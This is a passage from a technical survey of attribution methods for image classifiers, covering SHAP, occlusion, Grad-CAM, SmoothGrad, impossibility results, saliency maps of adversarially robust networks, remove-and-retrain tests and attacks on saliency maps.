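The formula also doesn't specify what it means for an input to be absent. One can set the absent input to a fixed baseline value, or average the classifier's output over the values that input usually takes given the other inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, chose such conditional averages for their method, SHAP, though some of its approximations treat the inputs as independent. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that these versions give very different results. So the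 theorem that the Shapley value is the only fair division does not determine a unique attribution. Some versions even give credit to inputs that the classifier never uses.

Different methods often explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method depends on choices such as the baseline, the path or what it means for a feature to be absent, and that a study should report these choices along with the map.

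### Occlusion and Grad-CAM

Occlusion tests removal directly. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of a picture with a grey square, ran the classifier again, and repeated this with the square in other positions. If $x_{\setminus R}$ is the picture with region $R$ covered, the credit of the region is

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$$

This number is exact for the chosen region and the chosen grey. However, a grey square is also new content with sharp edges, so a drop in the score can come from what the square adds as well as from what it hides. If the region contains both a cat's ear and a faint pattern, the square hides both at once.

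*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a method that produces smoother maps. It works with the last convolutional layer, where each of many grids of numbers, called feature maps, records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero:

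$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

It then enlarges the result to the size of the picture. In a ResNet-50 with 224 × 224 pictures, the last convolutional layer has only 7 × 7 positions, so each cell of the map corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of a whole CIFAR-10 picture.

At this resolution, a bright patch over a cat's face shows only where the evidence is. The patch would look the same whether the network was using the shape of the eyes, the texture of the fur or a pattern too faint for people to notice. Setting negative totals to zero also hides evidence against the class.

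### Attribution in the two-signal example

The two-signal example of Tsipras and colleagues shows how these methods treat a signal spread over many inputs. Its classifier weights the strong input by 2.94 and each of the 10,000 faint ones by 0.06, and a typical example with label +1 scores 20.9. Because the score is linear, most of the methods give each input the same credit, its weight times its value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that gradient times input and occluding single inputs give identical credits on linear models if occlusion sets the input to zero. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero also give this credit, because each input's contribution to the score doesn't depend on the other inputs.

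| | Strong input | One faint input | All faint inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.94 | 0.06 | 600, if all move the same way |
| Credit for the score | 2.94 | 0.0018, give or take 0.06 | 18, give or take 6 |

On a gradient map scaled so that the strong input is white, with a brightness of 255, every faint input has a brightness of about 5 and looks black. The map correctly shows how much the score depends on each input alone. An attacker changing only one input would have to lower the strong one by 7.1, or a faint one by 349, to bring the score down to zero. But lowering every faint input by just 0.035 would also bring the score to zero. The map therefore barely shows the direction in which the classifier is most vulnerable, because that direction is spread across inputs that each look black.

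A map of credit is no clearer. It looks like one bright dot surrounded by static, although the faint inputs together supply 18 of the 20.9 points, or 86%. The largest credit among the faint inputs is typically about 0.23, a thirteenth of the strong input's. Nearly half of the faint inputs have the wrong sign and so receive negative credit. The faint inputs' positive credits total about 248 points and their negative credits about −230, for a net 18.

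Adding up the credits over regions reveals the signal. Suppose the faint inputs form a 100 × 100 grid:

| Faint inputs added together | Average credit | Typical variation | Share of cases with the correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0018 | 0.06 | 51.2% |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 62% |
| 2,500 | 4.5 | 3 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 18 | 6 | 99.9% |

Adding up the credit given to each input works here because the strong and faint signals occupy separate inputs. In a photograph, the same pixels can carry both the outline of an ear and a faint pattern. Each pixel gets a single number covering both, so no sum of these numbers can separate them.

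The gradients also change if one explains the probability instead of the score. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) gives formulas for a model that passes a weighted sum through a curve, as this classifier does when it turns its score into a probability. At a score of 20.9 the curve is almost flat, so even the strong input's gradient is only about two billionths. Integrated gradients still divides the rise in probability, from 50% at the baseline to nearly 100%, in the same proportions as before, with 43 percentage points going to the faint inputs and 7 to the strong one.

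### Removing or replacing a signal

In this example, the answer to the removal question depends on what replaces the missing inputs. Each row starts from a typical example with label +1.

| Change | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | +1 |
| Strong input set to 0 | 18.0 | +1 |
| Strong input replaced by −1 | 15.1 | +1 |
| All faint inputs set to 0 | 2.9 | +1 |
| All faint inputs replaced by those of a −1 example | −15.1 | −1 |

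Occluding the strong input, the brightest spot on both maps, leaves the answer unchanged. Occluding all the faint inputs also leaves it unchanged, because either signal is enough when the other is absent. Only the replacement tests show that the faint inputs determine the answer when the two signals conflict. An occlusion test on one picture can also miss a difference in accuracy that appears over many examples. Removing the strong input lowers accuracy from 99.95% to 99.87%, while removing the faint ones lowers it to 95%.

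With conditional averages, as in Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP, the strong input's credit depends on the order in which inputs are added. A strong input of +1 means that the label is +1 with 95% probability, which raises the expected contribution of the faint inputs from 0 to 16.2 points. If the strong input is added first, it is credited with both its own 2.94 points and those 16.2, or about 19.1 in total. If it is added last, it gets only about 0.3, because the faint inputs have already made the label almost certain. Even if the classifier ignored the strong input, that input would still get 16.2 points when added first, which is an instance of Sundararajan and Najmi's objection. With a fixed baseline of zero, it would get no credit in any order.

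Conversely, an input can affect the score without predicting the label. Suppose one pixel records an object's brightness plus the lighting, and another records only the lighting. A good classifier subtracts the second from the first, so the lighting pixel gets substantial credit even if the lighting has nothing to do with the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and criticises many popular methods for giving them importance. The credit correctly describes how the classifier computes its score, because changing the lighting pixel changes the score. But a pixel with high credit need not be a useful feature in the MIT team's sense.

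### An impossibility result

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined whether a user can infer from credits how a classifier behaves when its inputs change. Their theorems cover every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function. They proved that for moderately rich classes of models, a condition neural networks easily meet, such a method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring this behavior.

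A case with one input shows why. Take a baseline of 0, an actual input of 1, and two functions that a small ReLU network can compute:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 2x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.75)$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the input a credit of 1 for both. But at the input $f$ is rising, while $g$ is past its peak and falling, so a user who sees only the credit cannot tell whether a slightly larger input would raise or lower the score. If the user guesses "raise" with probability $p$, the guess is right for $f$ with probability $p$ and for $g$ with probability $1-p$. These add up to 1, so the user's average accuracy over the two functions is no better than a coin toss.

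Zero credit is no more informative. The function $g - f$ is 0 at both points, so its input gets no credit, but its slope at $x = 1$ is −3. The input to the flat function described earlier gets a credit of 1 at a point where small changes have no effect. The theorems therefore also apply to the search for spurious features (inputs that a classifier should not rely on) and to recourse (advice about what someone could change to get a different decision).

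Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, but the theorems show that these properties do not determine how the classifier responds to small changes to the picture. This differs from Sarpong and Commey's summary of the result, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a few reasonable requirements at once.

This worst-case result shows that some networks in the class would mislead the user, not that every trained network does. For a linear classifier, dividing an input's credit by its difference from the baseline recovers the weight, which determines how the score responds to any change in that input. The plain input gradient is not complete, so the theorems do not cover it. It correctly gives the effect of a sufficiently small change but may be wrong about a larger one.

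Attribution can also suggest where to look for a fault. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule received identical credit despite having different neighbours. This prompted them to inspect the architecture, and they found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### Testing the classifier directly

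Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once a user has defined the behaviour of interest, running the model many times can work better than many complex attribution methods. For example, the user can increase an input to see whether the score rises, or place the same object on many backgrounds to see whether the background matters. The user still has to decide which changes count, but can then get the answer from the outputs without a separate theory of credit.

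The number of runs needed depends on how common the behaviour is. If at least 1% of the permitted changes reverse the answer, 300 random trials have at most about a 5% chance of missing them all, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Direct testing is therefore practical for common failures, however the network works internally.

Random sampling works badly for adversarial perturbations. In the two-signal example, random changes of 0.06 per input would have to move the score more than fifty times as far as they typically do to reverse the answer. No realistic number of trials would produce such a change, but a search that follows the gradient finds one at once.

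A successful perturbation shows that the decision depended on something the attacker altered. But without a transfer or relabelling test, the user cannot tell whether this was a predictive feature or a peculiarity of one network, as with Nakkiran's perturbations.

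## From 2017: what attribution maps show about non-robust features

Input-gradient maps of standard networks usually look like noise. For a clear photograph of a bird, the bright pixels are scattered over the whole picture, in the sky as well as on the bird. One explanation is that meaningless fluctuation in the map hides a real signal about the bird, which a better attribution method could reveal. Another is that the map is accurate, and looks like noise because the network responds to faint changes all over the picture, in patterns people cannot read. In that case, only a different network could produce a more readable map.

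### Averaging the noise away

SmoothGrad, which Daniel Smilkov and four colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the problem as fluctuation. It adds random noise to the picture, computes the gradient, repeats this $N$ times with fresh noise $\eta_i$, and averages the results:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla f(x+\eta_i)$$

The gradient of a ReLU network is likely to fluctuate because it can jump wherever one linear piece meets the next, an effect known since 2017 as shattered gradients. Sotoudeh and Thakur found large changes even between a picture and its adversarial version. Averaging also improves the maps by common measures. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies did better than the plain gradient on all eight measures, and integrated gradients fell between the two on each.

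However, apart from sampling error, the average gradient is the gradient of a different function, the network's average score over many noisy copies of the picture. In one of the settings tested, the noise has a standard deviation of 15% of the pixel range, which puts a noisy copy of a 224 × 224 picture about 58 units from the original in Euclidean distance. The largest perturbation within the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is about 6 units long. SmoothGrad therefore describes the network's behaviour over a region nearly ten times as wide as the one an attacker may use, and it can average out the slopes that the attacker exploits.

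A noisy map can also be entirely correct. The linear classifier described earlier, with 150,528 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 in a fine random pattern, has the same gradient at every picture. A map of that gradient's signs looks like static, and SmoothGrad returns the gradient unchanged. Averaging does alter the maps of real networks, so part of what their plain maps show must vary between nearby pictures. Still, the plain gradient gives the right slope for small enough changes, and one-step attacks would rarely succeed if these slopes were meaningless.

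### Faithful or meaningful

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* concludes from the second explanation that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, explanations of its decisions cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people. A faithful explanation has to include those features, and people cannot make sense of them. The paper criticises methods that build in expectations about how an explanation should look, such as SmoothGrad, because they hide features that the network uses and that predict the label. It proposes changing the training instead.

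How much this matters for a given decision depends on how far the network relied on non-robust features, which the relabelling experiments did not measure. The argument is also stronger for pixel maps than for other kinds of explanation. In the two-signal example, the statement that the faint inputs supply 18 of the 20.9 points is faithful and easy to understand, even though nobody would recognise the faint pattern. If Springer and colleagues are right that many fragile patterns belong to visible parts such as whiskers, a faithful map could show people where the evidence is but not what it consists of.

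### Maps of robust classifiers

If reliance on faint patterns makes the maps noisy, robust networks should have more readable maps without any smoothing, and researchers have repeatedly found that they do. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation to Tsipras and colleagues, who found that the gradients of robust networks match features that people notice. Other researchers reported in 2019 that robust networks' maps are sparser and follow the shapes and outlines of objects.

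Christian Etmann and colleagues offered a mathematical reason in 2019, for linear classifiers. The simplest case has a score $w^\top x$ with no added constant. The distance from a picture to the decision boundary is then

$$r = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos\varphi|$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the picture and the gradient $w$. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of 14 when measured from mid-grey, which corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.25 per value. If the boundary is 0.14 away, the cosine is 0.01, and the gradient has almost nothing in common with the picture. Moving the boundary to a distance of 1.4 requires a cosine of 0.1. In this case, resemblance to the picture and robustness are the same quantity measured in two ways, so the resemblance is not additional evidence about the classifier's reasons.

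The MIT team also proved a version of this for its model with two normal distributions, comparing the gradient with the line that connects the class averages. In the earlier example, the averages differ mostly in the first input, but the standard classifier puts a weight of 125 on the second input and 1 on the first, so its gradient is about 87 degrees from that line. Robust training with $\lambda = 10$ reduces the angle to about 26 degrees. The theorem covers the worst case, showing that the largest angle over all possible averages can be smaller for the robust classifier.

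### Testing a map by deleting pixels

The resemblance does not show that the bright pixels carry the information the classification depends on. Deleting the brightest pixels and checking whether accuracy falls cannot settle this, because the network was not trained on pictures damaged in this way. Blacking out a tenth of the values in a CIFAR-10 picture, if they average 0.5, changes the picture by a Euclidean distance of about 8.8, over 17 times the usual L2 budget. It also covers the picture with small, high-contrast specks, which could make a standard network misclassify it even if the deleted pixels contained no evidence.

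In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues avoided this with remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which deletes pixels from both the training and test pictures and trains a new network on the altered training pictures, so the black specks are no longer unfamiliar. They found that several attribution methods, including plain gradients, did no better than a random ranking of the pixels.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, extended the procedure. For each picture they ranked the pixels by the size of the gradient. They then made one dataset that kept only the top $k$% and another that kept only the bottom $k$%, with every other pixel set to zero. They trained a new network on each and compared the accuracies:

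$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A positive value means pixels with large gradients are more useful for classification than those with small ones. A random ranking gives zero on average. The team averaged five runs for each setting and used four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Fashion MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet pictures into ten broad classes.

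| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | two hidden layers | positive | positive and clearly larger |
| Fashion MNIST | two hidden layers | about the same as a random ranking for most $k$ | positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | negative for $k$ below about 40% | positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | negative for $k$ below about 40% | positive |

For an SVHN network trained with an L-infinity budget of only 2/255, the top 5% of pixels gave roughly 40% higher accuracy than the bottom 5%. Larger training budgets widened the gap on all four datasets. The team also tested three other convolutional designs at $k = 20\%$. The gap was about −5%, 2% and 1% with standard training, and about 15% with adversarial training at 6/255.

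The negative values on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 are surprising. A merely noisy map should give a result close to zero, and a map that accurately marks the most informative pixels should give a positive one. One possible reason is that a non-robust feature can be a fine pattern spread over many neighbouring pixels. Keeping only scattered pixels and setting the rest to zero would destroy the pattern, so the test may underestimate the importance of the features it is meant to locate.

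Retraining also assumes that the new network learns the same features as the original, which Shah and colleagues name as the test's main limitation. The selection of pixels can also carry information about the class. If a robust network's gradients trace the outline of a shoe, the new network could recognise the shoe from the positions of the remaining pixels, whatever their values. This may partly explain the advantage of robust networks. The team did find that filling the deleted pixels with random noise instead of zeros made no difference on CIFAR-10.

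### Bright pixels where nothing matters

Nobody knows for certain which pixels a network needs in a photograph, so Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, for which they did know. Each image stacks two 28 × 28 blocks in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other always contains the same kind of square pattern and carries no information about the class.

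Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test pictures correctly, and blanking the square pattern hardly ever changed a prediction. Yet the standard networks' gradient maps highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' maps highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. A standard network's map marks both where the digit is and where it would be in other pictures. To test this, they made a version of the images with the digit always in the top block. The maps of standard networks trained on these images highlighted only the digit. Accuracy fell to about 55% when the team moved the digit to the bottom block, so these networks had learned to detect digits only in the top block.

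A smaller case shows why leakage and vulnerability go together. A classifier receives five inputs. Four are 0, and the fifth, at a random position, is +1 or −1 and gives the label. A classifier that adds up the inputs is always right, but its gradient is 1 for every input, so the map does not show which one carried the signal. An attacker can change its answer by shifting all five inputs by just over 0.2 against the label. A second classifier counts only the part of each input that exceeds 0.5 in either direction, doubles it, and adds up the results. It is also always right, but its gradient is 2 at the signal and 0 everywhere else, and shifting the inputs by less than 0.5 does not change its answer.

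Shah and colleagues proved that leakage occurs in a more general version of this task. They showed that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has a solution, of the kind training tends towards, whose gradient is equally large at every position where the signal can occur and zero everywhere else. In their experiment with five possible positions, a standard network of 10,000 hidden units behaved this way. When a network of the same design was trained to resist changes of size 0.35, its gradient highlighted only the position that held the signal.

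Leakage does not fit neatly into either explanation of noisy maps. The standard network's map correctly shows that the score is sensitive to the empty block, since a faint trace of a digit there would change it. But the map misleadingly suggests that removing the square pattern would also change the score, when the pattern played no part in the answer. The informative content of BlockMNIST is a plainly visible digit, so an unhelpful gradient map does not prove that the network relies on patterns people cannot read.

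### Gradients that the predictions do not determine

Two networks can give identical predictions on every picture and still have completely different gradient maps. To see this, add the same function $g(x)$ to every class score. When the network turns scores into probabilities, the addition cancels:

$$\frac{e^{f_y(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

But the gradient of each score changes from $\nabla f_y$ to $\nabla f_y + \nabla g$. If $g$ is a large multiple of the total brightness inside a teapot-shaped region, the map for every class and every picture will show a teapot. The network's accuracy and its vulnerability to attacks on the loss don't change, because both depend only on the probabilities.

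Taking the gradient of the log-probability instead of the score removes this freedom:

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla f_y - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

Here $\nabla g$ has weight 1 in the first term and total weight 1 in the second, so it cancels. Shah and colleagues obtained the same results with loss gradients, which are log-probability gradients with the sign reversed. An arbitrary shared function therefore does not explain their negative values.

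The scores contain information beyond the probabilities, and this may still affect how readable the maps are. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, interpret each score as the logarithm, up to a constant, of a density that measures how typical the picture is of that class. The gradient then points in the direction that would make the picture more typical of the class. In their experiments, bringing this implicit density closer to the real distribution of pictures gave the gradients more structure and explanatory power, and moving it further away gave them less.

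This makes a readable map weaker evidence of why the network made a decision. Clearer wings can make a picture more typical of one bird species even if they don't distinguish it from the other candidate species. A score gradient might highlight the wings for that reason, and a viewer could easily conclude that the network had used them to tell the species apart.

### Robustness off the data manifold

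Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use the data manifold, the surface near which photographs lie, to explain why robust networks have readable maps. They prove that if a network is more robust to changes that leave this surface than to changes along it, its gradient lies approximately along the surface. A change along the surface turns one plausible photograph into another, so it looks meaningful, while a change away from it generally looks like noise.

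The earlier dimension estimates suggest how strong this preference has to be. If CIFAR-10 pictures of a class lie near a 20-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space, a gradient that is equally steep in every direction has only 0.65% of its squared length along the surface. For that share to reach half, the gradient has to be about 12 times as steep in each direction along the surface as in each direction away from it.

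Srinivas and Bordt confirmed the condition for networks trained adversarially, with a penalty on large gradients, or with random noise added to the pictures. To measure readability without human judges, they compared the networks' gradients with those of generative models, which learn what pictures look like. Readability rose with off-manifold robustness. They distinguish weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness, and report that the level affects both accuracy and the maps. The excessive level resembles what Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST, where training against large perturbations made networks ignore real changes to the digit.

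They also prove that the most accurate possible classifier meets their condition. This is consistent with the two-signal example, whose most accurate classifier is extremely vulnerable, because every faint input in that example varies freely, with a variance of 1. The data fill the whole space, so no direction leads away from them, and the faint features are on the data manifold. Robustness off the manifold can therefore make a map more readable while leaving the classifier dependent on faint patterns that real pictures contain.

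### Why L-infinity training produces sparse maps

Robust networks' maps are often sparse as well as readable, with a few bright pixels and many nearly black ones. Lunk and colleagues trace this to the shape of the perturbation budget. As the section on linearity showed, an attacker who may change every input by $\epsilon$ moves a linear score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. To a first approximation the same holds for the loss of a network, so adversarial training minimises

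$$L(x,y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1$$

where the L1 norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. Statisticians have long used L1 penalties to obtain sparse solutions.

Suppose a classifier can use two inputs, with signals of 1 and 0.8, and needs a total score of 1. An L1 penalty favours the weights (1, 0), because using the weaker input would require more total weight to reach the same score. An L2 penalty favours weights of about (0.61, 0.49), which use both inputs. L-infinity attacks lead to the L1 penalty, and L2 attacks lead to the L2 penalty.

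Lunk and colleagues prove a precise version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. They let the number of training examples and hidden units grow while the attack budget and the penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates, for example in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ examples and $n$ hidden units. The trained networks then approach a classifier with the lowest possible average loss. Where several classifiers achieve this, training selects one that minimises

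$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

The integral is the average L1 norm of the gradient over the data, and $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the network's weights have to be to compute $f$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between these two terms. The theorem applies to a variant of adversarial training that matches the standard method only for certain loss functions, and it does not cover deep networks.

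The team illustrated the selection with points in a plane. Inside a central square, both labels were equally likely, so the data did not determine where the boundary should run. Standard training produced a jagged boundary through the square. L-infinity training produced one largely parallel to the axes, so the gradient involved only one coordinate at a time. The boundary from L2 training ran roughly diagonally.

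The measure used for photographs was Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 if all the gradient values have the same magnitude and 1 if only one value is nonzero. Rescaling the gradient does not affect it, whereas a simple count of values below a threshold would make robust networks look sparser just because their gradients are smaller overall. A network with one hidden layer, trained to distinguish frogs from ships, had a sparsity of about 0.12 after standard training and 0.20 after adversarial training. The sparsity of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet also rose with the training budget. L2 adversarial training made ResNet-18 more robust but did not increase its sparsity, as the theory predicts.

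The sparsity figures for the frog and ship network are low in absolute terms. A list of 3,072 independent, normally distributed random numbers has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21. By this measure, the robust network's gradients were no sparser than noise, and the standard network's values were more even in size than noise. The team also notes that even the robust ResNet-50 had very few gradient values of exactly zero, though most were very small.

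### Whether a readable map shows better reasons

The L1 penalty would favour sparse gradients even if the inputs with nonzero gradients meant nothing to people, so sparsity alone is weak evidence that a network relies on meaningful features. L2 training separates the two properties. It did not make gradients sparser in Lunk and colleagues' experiments, but the gradients of Shah and colleagues' L2-robust networks highlighted only the digit in BlockMNIST.

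In another example, Lunk and colleagues computed gradients for two classes absent from a photograph of a hummingbird, "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The adversarially trained networks again had sparse, structured maps, while the standard network's maps looked like noise. Although this is only one picture, it shows that a structured map does not mean the class is present. A viewer who saw only the "tennis ball" map might wrongly conclude that the network had found good evidence for a tennis ball.

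Tests that don't rely on attribution maps provide better evidence. A network that keeps its accuracy under strong attacks cannot depend entirely on patterns that a small perturbation reverses, whatever its gradients look like. And if its gradients point towards changes that matter to people, following them should change what people see. The "wormholes" experiment described earlier tested this. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay that discusses it, the perturbations had a Euclidean length of up to 30, while the distance between typical ImageNet pictures is about 130. They changed people's judgements of pictures shown for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random perturbations with a length of 30 had no effect.

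In medicine, experts can mark the relevant part of a picture in advance. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) compared networks' attribution maps with the regions a clinician had marked on X-rays of fractures. They took one standard and five robust ImageNet networks and trained a new last layer in each to detect fractures, keeping the other layers frozen. Under an attack of 4/255, the robust networks kept between 69% and 87% accuracy, while the standard one fell to 0%. Najafi and colleagues report that the robust networks' maps agreed better with the clinician's markings.

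The comparison cannot isolate robustness as the cause, because the networks differed in design and the standard network was also the least accurate on unmodified X-rays, at 93.5% compared with 97.6% to 99.2% for the others. More fundamentally, agreement with a clinician measures whether a map is plausible. If a network detected fractures partly from a mark left by the X-ray machine, a map that faithfully showed this would disagree with the clinician.

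"Better reasons" can also mean reasons that lead to more accurate predictions, and by that standard the classifier with the readable map may be the worse one. In the two-signal example, the robust classifier has a clear map with one bright input, but it makes more mistakes on unmodified examples than the standard classifier does.

### Maps that survive random weights

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a minimum requirement for any attribution method. The method's map should change if a network's trained weights are replaced with random ones, or if the network is trained on random labels, because such a network has learned nothing about the classes. According to Shah and colleagues' summary of this and related work, plain gradients met the requirement, but several methods with better-looking maps failed, including gradient times input and integrated gradients.

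Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline both assign zero attribution to black pixels, whatever the network's weights. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so the map shows the shape of the digit even for a random network. A viewer who judges a map by whether it shows the object would prefer these methods for a property that doesn't depend on the network.

A map can pass the test and still be uninformative. Plain gradients passed it, but they did worse than a random ranking when Shah and colleagues tested standard networks on CIFAR-10.

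### Maps that change while the answer stays the same

Attackers can also target the saliency map. Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou showed in 2017 that an imperceptible perturbation can drastically change it without changing the network's predicted label.

This is possible because the score and its slope can change independently. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) \approx \nabla f(x) + H\delta$$

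where the matrix $H$, the Hessian, describes how the score curves around the picture. Take the score $10 + 100ab$ for two pixels with values $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0$. The score is 10, and the gradient is 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. If an attacker changes the pixels to $a = 0$ and $b = 0.01$, the score is still exactly 10, but now the gradient is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. A change of 0.01 has moved the whole map from one pixel to the other. Both maps are correct about small changes to their own picture, so the fault lies in treating either of them as the explanation for a whole neighbourhood of similar pictures.

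Bhusal and colleagues derive a bound on this instability for a model that passes a single weighted sum through a curve $H$:

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

Lower curvature and smaller weights make the gradient more stable. But the gradient of such a model is always a multiple of $w$, so a perturbation can only make the map brighter or dimmer, or reverse its signs. It cannot shift brightness from one part of the picture to another, and those shifts are what worry users. The bound motivates the experiments but does not explain such shifts.

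They compared standard networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an added block that blurs an early layer's activity. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is higher for sparser maps, and instability with a score that relates changes in the map to changes in the network's output.

| Dataset and training | Correct, unmodified | Correct, under attack | Sparsity | Instability relative to output |
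|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, standard | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion MNIST, adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |

Adversarial training made the attribution maps sparser. It also made them more stable when random noise was added to the images, but less stable relative to the network's output. These two stability results may be compatible because a robust network's output changes less under the same noise, so the same change in the map is larger relative to the change in output. Blurring clearly helped on Fashion MNIST but hardly helped on CIFAR-10.

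Participants in a 65-person study rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and more trustworthy. These ratings show that people prefer such maps, but not that the maps help them predict what the network will do. Shah and colleagues point out that a map that never changed would be perfectly stable and explain nothing, and that a correct explanation of an unstable network must also be unstable.

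Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, stabilise maps by training with larger steps. If the loss around a solution has curvature $h$ and the step size is $\eta$, each step multiplies the remaining error in the weight by $1 - \eta h$, so the error grows once $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. Raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.1 therefore lowers the maximum curvature of a solution from 200 to 20. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions near the end of training, lower curvature with respect to the weights also means lower curvature with respect to the picture, and so a more stable gradient. They report competitive accuracy and stability for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on a small subset of ImageNet, using about a quarter of the computation needed to penalise curvature directly.

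The method often fails for maps based on attention, the weights a transformer uses to mix information between patches. These weights are usually positive and add to 1. If nearly all the weight falls on one patch, an attacker can move it to another, and larger training steps make this concentration more likely. When Mehrpanah and colleagues used a form of attention whose weights need not add to 1, larger steps made these maps more stable as well.
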